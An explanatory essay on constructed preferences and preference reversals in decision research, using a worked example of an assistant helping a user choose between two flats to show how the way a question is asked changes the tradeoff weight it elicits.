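# Eliciting a person's tradeoffs when preferences form only at the moment of choice

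## What does it mean that preferences form at the moment of choice?

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or making a choice, instead of retrieving it from memory. The psychologist Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, traced the idea to two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking people what they wanted produced systematically different answers. This finding conflicts with economists' usual assumption that people come to a decision with their options already ranked. It is also a problem for a doctor, an adviser, an AI assistant or anyone else who decides on another person's behalf, because they need to know how that person would trade one goal against another, and the person may have no settled answer.

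Suppose a user asks an assistant to choose between two flats. Flat A costs $1,400 a month and has a 50-minute commute. Flat B costs $1,800 a month and has a 20-minute commute. Rent and commuting time are the attributes, meaning the features of an option that matter to the person. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for how well language models adapt to individual users, defines the direction of a person's preference on an attribute separately from how much that attribute matters relative to the others. Here the user clearly wants lower rent and a shorter commute, and only how much each matters is in doubt.

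An additive value model makes the doubt precise. It scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results:

V = w · v(rent) + (1 − w) · v(commute)

The weight w is the share of total value that comes from moving rent from the worst to the best level in its stated range. Commuting time gets the rest, 1 − w. Suppose rents range from $1,200 to $2,000 and commutes from 10 to 60 minutes. Both scales are linear, with the lowest figure scoring 1 and the highest scoring 0.

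| | Rent | v(rent) | Commute | v(commute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | $1,400 | 0.75 | 50 min | 0.2 |
| Flat B | $1,800 | 0.25 | 20 min | 0.8 |

The totals follow directly:

V(A) = 0.75w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.55w

V(B) = 0.25w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.55w

Flat A wins when 1.1w exceeds 0.6, so when w is above about 0.545.

Few people think in weights, so it helps to convert w into a tradeoff rate, the amount of one attribute a person would give up for one unit of another. On these scales, a dollar of rent is worth w/800 and a minute of commute is worth (1 − w)/50, so the rate is 16(1 − w)/w dollars of monthly rent per minute. At the cut-off, the rate is $13.33, which matches the $400 extra that flat B costs divided by the 30 minutes it saves. A user who would pay less than $13.33 a month to shorten the commute by a minute should take flat A.

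The model simplifies preferences in two ways. On its straight-line scales, cutting a commute from 60 minutes to 50 is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 20 to 10, and its sum can't represent a user who minds a long commute less when the rent is low. A more accurate model would use curved scales or add terms, but it would need more numbers from the user, and even the one number the simpler model needs is hard to elicit.

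Suppose the user's answer to one question implies w = 0.6, or $10.67 a minute. Flat A then wins by 0.53 to 0.47. The same user's answer to a differently worded question that afternoon implies w = 0.5, or $16 a minute, and flat B wins by 0.525 to 0.475. An assistant that asked only one of the questions would recommend a flat with no sign that the recommendation depended on the wording.

### Three umpires

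How the assistant should interpret the two answers depends on what a preference is. Slovic opens with a story that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used in 1990 to lay out the possibilities. In it, three baseball umpires discuss how they call balls and strikes.

One umpire says, "I call them as I see them." On this view, values exist just as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. The user has a true w, and 0.6 and 0.5 are two imperfect measurements of it. If the errors are random, more questions help, and the average of 0.55 is a sensible estimate. That is just above the cut-off, so flat A wins by 0.005 points.

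Another umpire says, "I call them as they are." On this view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. One question should be enough, and a user who gives two different answers must have misread one of the questions.

The last umpire says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, people build the value as they answer, so there was no w before the assistant asked, and the average of 0.55 describes only the mix of questions the assistant happened to ask. If it had used the second wording twice and the first once, the average would have been 0.533 and flat B would have won.

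Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the last umpire best. Slovic applies this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes, jobs, cars and surgical treatments. People faced with such options use whatever method gets them to an answer. They start from a convenient number and adjust it, go by the most important attribute alone, ignore what the options have in common, or bring in a new attribute that supports one side. The flat user might start from last year's rent when asked for a dollar figure, but decide that money comes first when asked to choose. Both methods are reasonable, and they may lead to different values of w.

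Biased questions can lead a person to give conflicting answers even if they already have a preference, so conflicting answers alone do not show that preferences form at the moment of choice. The dispute is over whether there is an existing preference for even a carefully worded question to measure.

Constructing a preference at the moment of choice does not make it arbitrary. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they must work out specific preferences from more basic values. The user may care firmly about saving money and about having evenings at home, but never have needed to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than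 archaeology, and propose a "building code" for doing it. Their comparison implies that this work can be done well or badly.

### Two invariance principles

Theories of rational choice assume that a person's preferences don't depend on how the options are described or on the method used to elicit them. The user with two weights violates this assumption.

Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same ranking. In their 1986 paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman rank the principles behind expected utility theory by their appeal. Many theorists had challenged some of these principles, but all had accepted invariance, which seemed so basic that most models assumed it without stating it. Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the person, on reflection, would see them as versions of the same problem.

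People fail that test even on serious decisions. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report, people read the results of two treatments for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, and another read that 10 die. Each group read about radiation therapy in the same terms, with all 100 patients surviving treatment or none dying. Of the people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was just as strong among experienced physicians as among clinic patients. In the flat case, the user should rank the flats the same way whether flat B is described as $400 more a month or $4,800 more a year, but may not.

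Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference yield the same ranking. Slovic compares this to finding the heavier of two objects. One can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each in turn on a sliding scale, and the same object comes out heavier. Choosing between flat A and flat B is like using the pan balance. Matching is like using the sliding scale, because the user fills in a missing value, such as the rent at which flat B would be just as good as flat A. The user with w = 0.6 answers $1,720, which implies that flat B at $1,800 is worse than flat A. If the same user then picks flat B in a straight choice, the two methods have produced opposite rankings, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

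Slovic notes that nobody can represent a person's preferences as utility maximisation without both kinds of stability. For the flats, the formula for V still works, but the user has supplied no single w to put into it.

Both principles apply only where the two versions are equivalent. If a question emphasizes rent, the user may suspect that rents are about to rise, and giving rent more weight is then a sensible response to that hint. An assistant can remove some of these differences by always stating the options in one form, such as monthly rent and door-to-door minutes. Tversky and Kahneman point out that eyesight does something similar without effort, so a white circle seen at a sharp angle in dim light still looks white and round. People do not recast decisions into a standard form like this, so it would help if the assistant did it for them, though it would still have to choose which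 question to ask.

### Disagreement, ignorance and changes of mind

Several more familiar problems also produce conflicting weights, and each calls for a different remedy.

If a couple were looking for the flat, one partner might hold firmly to 0.6 and the other to 0.5. The assistant would then face a problem of fairness or bargaining between two people who each know what they want. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who train language models on people's ratings are too quick to treat conflicting ratings as this kind of problem. Researchers should first ask whether each rating expresses a preference at all, and only then how to combine ratings from different people. The paper compares the ratings that the same person gave for the harmfulness of two requests that meant the same thing in different words. On a 100-point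 scale, 16.7% of these paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The sample covers only three pairs of requests, which the researchers themselves judged equivalent, and about 71% of the paired ratings lay within 15 points of each other. Still, some of what looks like disagreement between people is inconsistency in one person's ratings.

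Ghafouri and colleagues also separate constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give when there is nothing to have a preference about. For example, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and these ratings carry no information about that person's values. The two answers from the user choosing a flat do carry some information, because rent and time are real concerns and each question brought out a legitimate way of weighing them.

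A lack of facts is easier to fix. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) observes that a shopper who has never heard of lug depth cannot say what depth of tread a hiking boot should have. A plain question is enough for some features, while others require examples or an explanation. When 25 people were asked about ten features of a sweater, every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so these figures do not separate preferences that the help uncovered from preferences that it produced. In the paper's formal model, every simulated user has a hidden target item whose features fix the right answers in advance, and a preference never changes once formed. That suits a user who lacks knowledge,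 but the user choosing a flat already knows both rents and both commutes. If the assistant supplies every fact that user could want and the two wordings still yield 0.6 and 0.5, a lack of facts did not cause the difference.

People also really do change their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats change over time and construction through interaction as separate properties of preferences. A user who has a child may come to value time at home more, and should then give commuting more weight next month as well, under either wording. A preference constructed while making a choice tends to fade. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) showed this with a choice much like the one between the flats. In the study, 28 students rated features of jobs before seeing any offers, just after choosing between two offers, and a week later.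 One job had an 18-minute commute and a private office but paid slightly below the industry average and gave little holiday. The other paid more and gave more holiday, but had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle.

Before choosing, the students gave the same average weight, 5.7 out of 8, to attributes that favoured the job they later chose and to attributes that counted against it. Just after choosing, the averages were 5.9 for the favourable attributes and 4.57 for the unfavourable ones. A week later they were 5.16 and 4.75, so most of the gap had closed. Ratings of how desirable each feature was also shifted with the choice, and a week later they were back at their starting level. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the desirability ratings fell back within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that had chosen the higher salary and longer commute,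 and Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for it.

The jobs were imaginary, and the shifts strengthened the students' existing leanings without reversing them. Even so, the result bears on when an assistant should ask. A user who has just warmed to flat A will probably give rent more weight than they would next week, so an assistant should not store that weight as a lasting fact about them.

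### Ask, infer or defer

An assistant that has to act on the user's behalf has three options: ask the user how to make the tradeoff, infer a resolution from what it already knows, or defer by returning the undecided choice to the user.

Current systems already contain rules of this kind. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a film-booking assistant that is instructed to act when the user's intent is clear, to suggest an option and wait for confirmation when a preference points to a best match, and to ask when several options remain and nothing the user has said separates them. Under these rules, if the user choosing a flat said they liked cheaper options, the assistant could sort the flats by rent but could not take the cheapest without confirmation. The instructions also tell the assistant to overwrite a stored preference when its strength changes. For the user choosing a flat, the assistant would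 then record an effect of wording as a change of mind, and the stored preference would depend on which question was asked last.

Kanwal and Tran conclude from the experimental evidence that eliciting a preference affects how it forms, so an assistant cannot ask users about their preferences without influencing their answers.

Inference can have the same problem even though the user answers nothing. The assistant must get w from somewhere, and if it asks a language model what such a user would want, the answer may depend on how it asks. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in the dollar values that language models attach to items, which vary with how the question is asked and which model is used. People are inconsistent too, so the model's judgements should be compared with the human judgements they replace. Even a perfectly consistent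 model could assign values that the user does not hold.

An assistant that leaves the decision to the user still has to choose how to display the options. It must decide which flat to list first and whether to show the extra rent by the month or by the year.

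## How does the way of asking change the answer?

Research on gambling produced the first clear preference reversals. In 1968 Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people went mainly by the chances of winning and losing when they rated bets or chose between them, but mainly by the amounts of money when they named a price. Slovic's explanation is that someone who likes a bet prices it by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward for the chance of losing, but the adjustment is rough and the price stays too close to the starting figure.

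If that is right, some pairs of bets should lead people to contradict themselves. Given a safer bet with a high chance of a modest win and a long shot with a low chance of a large one, people should often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 paper, *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, reported three experiments in which many people did this. The experiments varied whether participants named buying or selling prices, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage.

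Those participants were college students in a laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took the test to gamblers in Las Vegas, on the floor of the Four Queens casino. One pair of bets, in chips worth 25 cents each, was:

- Safer bet: win 12 chips with probability 11/12, otherwise lose 24
- Long shot: win 79 chips with probability 2/12, otherwise lose 5

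Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often, but about 88% of them set a higher minimum selling price on the long shot. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. Knowing a gambler's choice therefore barely helped predict which bet they would price higher.

After another experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He had also bid three times on each bet. He bid 400 points every time for the safer bet, its full prize, despite the risk of losing 100. For the long shot he bid 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

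Such a pattern can cost money. Suppose the student would trade at the prices he first bid. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 500 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would have no bet and 100 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Slovic reports that some participants kept to their pattern and could have lost money this way indefinitely.

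The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found this hard to believe. In 1979 they published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The experiments, based on a list of thirteen objections, still produced the reversals. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, and let participants say they were indifferent. They had economists run the sessions in case people behaved differently in front of psychologists. They also tested whether participants were bargaining, since sellers habitually ask for more than they would accept.

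Researchers often guard against bargaining with a selling procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. Collins and James (2015) describe it as the usual counterpart to straight choice in this research. The participant names a minimum price, and a random draw then sets the offer. If the offer meets the minimum, the participant sells at the offered price. Overstating the minimum therefore can't raise the sale price, but it can rule out offers the participant would have accepted.

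Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants, and also found many reversals. Researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People looking for a flat face no such penalties. Most rent only once every few years, and they never find out what living in the other flat would have been like.

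### Circular preferences or mismatched methods

Some theorists responded by giving up transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Whether the evidence called for this was unclear, because a reversal can arise in two ways. Write H for the safer bet, L for the long shot, and C(H) and C(L) for the prices a person sets on them. In a standard reversal, the person chooses H over L but sets C(L) above C(H). If procedure invariance holds, the person is indifferent between each bet and its price, and the following chain holds, where ~ means "is as good as" and ≻ means "is better than":

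C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L) ≻ C(H)

A person may choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. If each price matches what the bet is worth to them, their preferences run in a circle. But if procedure invariance fails, so that pricing and choosing can produce different rankings, the person may have a consistent ranking that the prices misstate. One choice and two prices are not enough to tell these cases apart.

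In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished circular preferences from prices that don't match choices by adding a sure sum of money between a participant's prices for two bets. Suppose a participant chooses bet H over bet L, but prices H at $4 and L at $7. The researchers also ask the participant to choose between $5 and each bet. If the prices reflect the participant's preferences, the participant should choose L over $5 and $5 over H. Combined with the original choice of H over L, these answers are circular. Any other pair of answers fits a consistent ranking and shows that at least one price was out of line with the choices.

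| L or $5? | H or $5? | Ranking, best first | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | $5 | None (circular) | Intransitive choices |
| $5 | $5 | $5, H, L | L overpriced |
| L | H | H, L, $5 | H underpriced |
| $5 | H | H, $5, L | L overpriced and H underpriced |

The study used 18 sets, each with two bets and a sum of money. The researchers fixed the sums in advance, so they could diagnose a reversal only when the sum fell between the participant's prices for the two bets.

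Standard reversals, in which a person chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, made up 45% of the responses, and the opposite kind made up only 4%. Careless slips that were equally likely in choosing and in pricing would have produced both kinds equally often, though there are more elaborate accounts based on noise. Of the reversals that the researchers could diagnose, about 10% were intransitive and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the diagnosed reversals. Overpricing here means only that the price was higher than the person's choices implied. The test cannot show whether the price or the choice was closer to what the person really wanted.

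An assistant could easily miss this inconsistency if it checked a user's answers by asking more questions of the same type. Most of these participants were consistent as long as they were only choosing, so the answers would usually agree with one another.

### Why dollar answers give dollars more weight

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, explain the overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Converting between units takes effort and introduces error, and a question that calls for an answer in dollars may draw attention to attributes already in dollars. A bet's prize and price are both in dollars, so the prize should count for more when people price a bet than when they choose between bets.

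They first tested the idea on predictions, where preferences play no part. They gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve large companies: its 1986 market value in dollars and its 1987 profit rank. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. The dollar figure had a relative weight of 0.64 in the dollar predictions but 0.32 in the rank predictions, even though both groups had the same facts and a chance at a $75 prize for accuracy.

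Participants might have started from the number given in the same units as their answer and adjusted it too little. To rule this out, the researchers ran a version in which nobody had to produce a number. Participants saw pairs of students, one with a better grade in one course and the other with a better class rank in another, and picked the one they thought would do better in History. Those predicting the higher grade picked the student with the better grade 56% of the time, against 49% for those predicting the higher rank. This gap is much smaller than in the company study, so adjusting too little from a starting number probably explains part of the effect on numerical answers, but not all of it.

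Compatibility also predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. Slovic and colleagues offered 248 students some bets for cash and others for cinema passes, a dinner or a holiday. The reversal rate was 41% with cash prizes and 24% with the others. The researchers had not expected reversals to disappear, since people can put a dollar value on a trip to Hawaii, though with some difficulty.

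Reversals also occur when no risk is involved. The same researchers asked 169 students about delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Over four such pairs, students chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but set a higher price on it only 25% of the time. In 52% of responses, students chose the earlier payment but priced the later one higher, and in 3% they did the opposite. People price options one at a time but choose between them side by side, and this difference alone might have caused the reversals. So the researchers had another 184 students rate each payment's attractiveness from 0 to 20, again one at a time but without naming a dollar amount. Reversals between choice and rating fell to 11%.

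### Choosing and matching

Compatibility has more trouble with a problem about road safety from Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, which first appeared in 1988. About 600 people a year die in traffic accidents in Israel, and the ministry of transportation is considering two programmes:

| | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
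| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

Programme X prevents 70 more casualties than the alternative for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same four figures with one missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. If someone wrote that X should cost $40 million, for example, the researchers inferred that this person would reject X at its listed cost of $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured X.

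Different people did the two tasks, so the problem does not show any one person reversing their preference. But a gap of 63 percentage points is far too large to come from a chance difference between the groups.

Tversky and colleagues explain the difference between choice and matching by prominence, meaning that the most important attribute carries more weight in choice than in matching. A person who is choosing can take the programme that saves more lives, which is easy to do and to defend. Matching rules out this shortcut because the person has to say how much money balances how many lives. Slovic had seen the same tendency in 1975. He asked people to make pairs of options equally attractive, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and in a later session asked them to choose between the options they had equated. They tended to take whichever was better on the more important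 attribute, rather than choosing at random as people would between equally good options.

Slovic and colleagues separated the two effects by having 200 students evaluate twelve pairs of bets in several ways. All the students chose between the bets and priced them. Some also filled in a missing probability, and others filled in a missing prize.

| Task | Share of answers favouring the safer bet |
|---|---|
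| Choice | 76% |
| Matching on probability | 73% |
| Matching on the prize | Just under half |
| Pricing | 37% |

Compatibility explains the gap between the two kinds of matching, since people gave more weight to whichever attribute they had to fill in. If compatibility were the only effect, choice would fall midway between them, because a choice has no units. Instead, people gave probability as much weight in choice as in matching on probability. Slovic and colleagues conclude that probability is the prominent attribute of a bet and therefore gets extra weight in choice. They concede that they had no reason to expect this before seeing the results, although earlier work had found that probability also dominates when people rate bets.

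Prominence may be the bigger problem for a decision like renting a flat. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) studied choices without risk, such as between options that differ in price and quality. They found that prominence had a much stronger effect than simple scale compatibility. People favoured the option that was better on the main attribute most often when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option, less often when they gave ratings, and least often when they matched or gave a monetary value.

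*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) explains the difference by the aim of the task. People give the main attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Three studies supported this account. It also applies to some standard tools of decision analysis, such as choice-based matching, which finds the point of indifference through a series of choices. The person still has to tell two options apart at each step, so the method is not a neutral way to find a tradeoff rate.

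Prominence and compatibility can also work together. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. In one comparison, Slovic reports, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but were willing to pay more for the computer, and 41% of respondents showed this reversal. Cleaner air is easier to justify as a choice, while a computer brings shop prices to mind. Some of the choice questions were also about money, such as which improvement the person would pay more for. People could therefore pick one improvement and then give a higher figure for the other when they had to state amounts.

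### A weight for each kind of question

Tversky and colleagues express these effects in a contingent weighting model, in which the weight depends on the type of answer, or response mode. For the flats, the single weight w becomes w(m), where m is the response mode:

V(m) = w(m) · v(rent) + [1 − w(m)] · v(commute)

The scores for rent and commute stay the same however the question is asked. Procedure invariance is the special case in which the weighting w(m) is also the same for every method of asking m.

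The user with a weight of 0.6 answered $1,720 when asked to fill in flat B's rent. If that weight held for every question, the assistant could predict what commute the same user would say makes flat B, at its actual rent of $1,800, as good as flat A. It would have to be 12.5 minutes, because paying $400 to save 37.5 minutes comes to $10.67 a minute, the same rate as in the first answer.

Under the compatibility hypothesis, asking for an answer in minutes should make commuting weigh more, so the user might instead say 25 minutes, which implies a weight of 0.5 on rent.

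| What the user fills in | Answer | w(m) | Actual figure for flat B | Better flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of flat B | $1,720 | 0.6 | $1,800 | A |
| Commute from flat B | 25 minutes | 0.5 | 20 minutes | B |

Both questions are neutrally worded matching questions about the same flat. They differ only in which number the user must supply.

The outcome of a straight choice depends on which attribute is prominent for this user. If it is the commute, choosing should lower the weight on rent, perhaps to about the 0.5 from the question about minutes, and the user takes flat B. If it is the rent, the weight should rise, and the user takes flat A. In both cases the choice would resemble the answer to one of the matching questions, much as choice resembled matching on probability in the experiment with bets. An assistant could mistake that agreement for confirmation of the user's true weight.

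The model for bets is similar, but it multiplies the attributes instead of adding them. A person ranks a chance P of winning X dollars by P · X^α when choosing and by P · X^β when pricing. If money counts for more in pricing than in choosing, β is larger than α. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman fitted the model separately to each of 179 people's answers, and Slovic and colleagues report that β was larger than α for 87% of them.

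The model also explains why people overprice mainly the long shots. In pricing, a bet is worth the sure sum Y that satisfies Y^β = P · X^β, so Y = X · P^(1/β). The equivalent sum in choice uses α instead of β. If α = 1 and β = 1.25, this shift in weight raises the value of a 10% chance of $100 from $10 in choice to $15.85 in pricing, but raises the value of a 90% chance of $100 only from $90 to $91.92.

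The model has a separate weight for every response mode and could fit almost any set of reversals, so most of its predictive power comes from compatibility and prominence, which specify which weight should go up. Slovic and colleagues admit that they have no independent measure of how compatible an attribute is with a response, but argue that experimenters can vary compatibility, as they did by replacing cash with cinema passes.

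The way of asking may also change the rule people use to combine probability and prize, not only the weight they give each. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) collected ratings and prices for gambles, and contingent weighting did not fit the results. Under certain conditions, they could explain both sets of answers with the same underlying values by assuming that people add the value of the probability to the value of the prize when rating a gamble, and multiply the two when pricing it. If people change the rule in this way, an assistant could not translate an answer from one type of question to another just by correcting the weight.

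### One option at a time

Even when the type of answer stays the same, a preference can also flip depending on whether people see the options side by side or one at a time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many such cases. In one, participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over the revenue from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When participants saw the two side by side, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

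Participants in that study judged between the two settlements in one condition and rated them in the other, so the type of answer changed too. Another study in the review kept the type of answer fixed. Students imagined hiring a programmer who could work in a language called KY, and said what salary they would pay. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

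| | Average salary, seen together | Average salary, seen separately |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee and colleagues explain this by how easy each attribute is to judge on its own. Students know what a 4.9 average means, but few could say whether 70 programs in an unfamiliar language is a lot until they see a candidate who has written only 10. Attributes that are hard to judge alone therefore count for more in a side-by-side comparison.

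How easily someone can judge a value depends on what else they know. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admissions test. People who see only one applicant and know nothing about the test will give either one about the same rating. Someone who knows the average score will think both applicants are good if it is 500, but will think the first is good and the second is bad if it is 600. Knowing the best and worst possible scores lets people distinguish the applicants more finely, and the narrower that range is, the bigger the difference appears.

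Someone looking for a flat may see the options together or one at a time. Hsee and colleagues describe a home buyer who first sees several houses on the market, rejects them all, and then has to accept or reject new ones as they come up. The same buyer might want a different house in each phase. Suppose the user choosing between flats A and B is new to the city. They know what $1,400 a month means for their budget but not whether 50 minutes is a long commute there. If the assistant sends the flats on different days, the user will probably judge them mainly by rent, which favors flat A. If it shows them together, the 30-minute difference in commute is easier to notice, which helps flat B. Mentioning the city's average commute could also change the answer. An average of 35 minutes would put the flats on opposite sides of it, while an average of 55 would make both commutes look good.

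### Which considerations come first

According to query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as why to own something and why not to. They take these one at a time, in an order set by the type of decision. The earlier questions bring up more reasons, partly because recalling the first reasons makes it harder to remember others.

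Johnson and colleagues used the theory to explain why people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. They asked participants to list their thoughts and scored the order from −1, when every thought that lowered the object's value came first, to +1, when every thought that raised it came first. Both groups tended to start with the object's good points, but sellers did so more strongly (0.62) than buyers (0.26). When the researchers had people consider the two sides in the reverse of their usual order, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. This result is better evidence than the lists alone, because people might list reasons to justify a price they have already chosen.

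For the flats, query theory predicts effects that scale compatibility does not. An assistant could start from flat A and ask whether the user would pay $400 more to save 30 minutes, or start from flat B and ask whether the user would travel 30 minutes longer to save $400. Both are yes-or-no questions, so the answer has no units to match either rent or travel time. But a user who starts from flat A may first think of reasons to keep the money, and one who starts from flat B may first think of reasons to keep the time. If so, users should give rent more weight when asked the first question, and asking them to think first of reasons for the other flat should narrow the gap.

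### Rewording the options

The examples so far change the question, the display or the order of people's thoughts. Framing experiments, like the one with the two lung cancer treatments, reword the options themselves. In the best-known type, people choose between a certain outcome and a risky one. If 600 lives are at stake, the certain outcome can be described as 200 people being saved or as 400 people dying. People usually lean towards the certain option when they read about gains and towards the risky one when they read about losses.

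One objection is that such descriptions mention different parts of the outcome. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this objection in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, with 906 people online and 521 students. Each option's description gave only the good part of the outcome, only the bad part, or both. There were therefore nine combinations in the gain version and nine in the loss version, which made 81 ways to compare the two versions. Whether the descriptions sounded good or bad explained much of the variation in people's choices. Unexpectedly, some framing effect remained even when both options were fully described, but only 97 people faced that choice.

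DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 people whose demographics closely matched US Census data. This time, 477 of them chose between completely described options. All the earlier effects appeared again, including the one for complete descriptions. The objection was partly right, because mismatched descriptions cause some of the framing effect, but the effect remains when descriptions are complete and matched.

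The reason for the remaining effect is less clear. In a poster on all three samples, DeKay (2024) reported that none of the models he tested fully explained it. In the later published replication, a rescaled version of one theory did. That theory holds that people respond to whether the outcomes in a description are explicitly good or bad. Because DeKay developed the rescaled version while working on these effects, it still needs to be tested on new problems.

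Choosing between the flats involves no gamble, so these effects may differ in size here. But the experiments are a reason for an assistant to state both the rent and the commute for each flat, rather than describe flat A only as cheap and flat B only as close to work. The assistant would still have to choose whether to say that the user saves 30 minutes with flat B or loses 30 minutes with flat A.

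## Is there a stable preference underneath?

The contingent weighting model gives the user choosing a flat a separate weight for each kind of question. Rent has a weight of 0.6 when the user fills in a rent and 0.5 when they fill in a commute. The model does not specify whether the user has one underlying weight that both questions distort.

The simplest possibility is that the user has a stable weight and reports it with error. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which says that people have coherent preferences but their choices reflect them only after enough practice and with enough at stake. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue instead in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that a person's first answer can be largely arbitrary and that later answers are then consistent with it. The user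 may also have no complete ranking, so that for some pairs of flats they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good.

### Errors that do not cancel out

If the errors were random, asking each question several times and taking the middle answer should make most reversals disappear. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) ran this test in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* They assumed that a person who faces the same two options repeatedly picks each one with some probability, in which case chance alone can produce a pattern that looks like bias. In their illustration, 100 people find a safer bet and a long shot equally good on balance, and the third option is a sure sum slightly above what the bets are worth to them. If each person chose once between every pair of options, about 12 or 13 people would give circular answers that match the standard reversal,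 and only two or three would give the opposite kind.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked 184 people to make the same choices many times. The safer bet was an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot was a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times per sum, which let the researchers estimate the sum each person found as good as the bet. In other rounds, participants used a slider to value each bet directly four times, and the researchers took the median. The slider task never mentioned prices, buying or selling.

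| | Average value inferred from choices | Average value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |

Twelve people showed the standard reversal with the inferred values, compared with 117 with the stated values. In each case, one person showed the opposite reversal. Nearly half the participants valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times.

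Carelessness can't explain the mismatch between stated values and choices, because participants were consistent within each format. People who stated a high value for one long shot also tended to do so for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between people's stated values for a long shot and the values inferred from their choices was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either set of answers the true preference.

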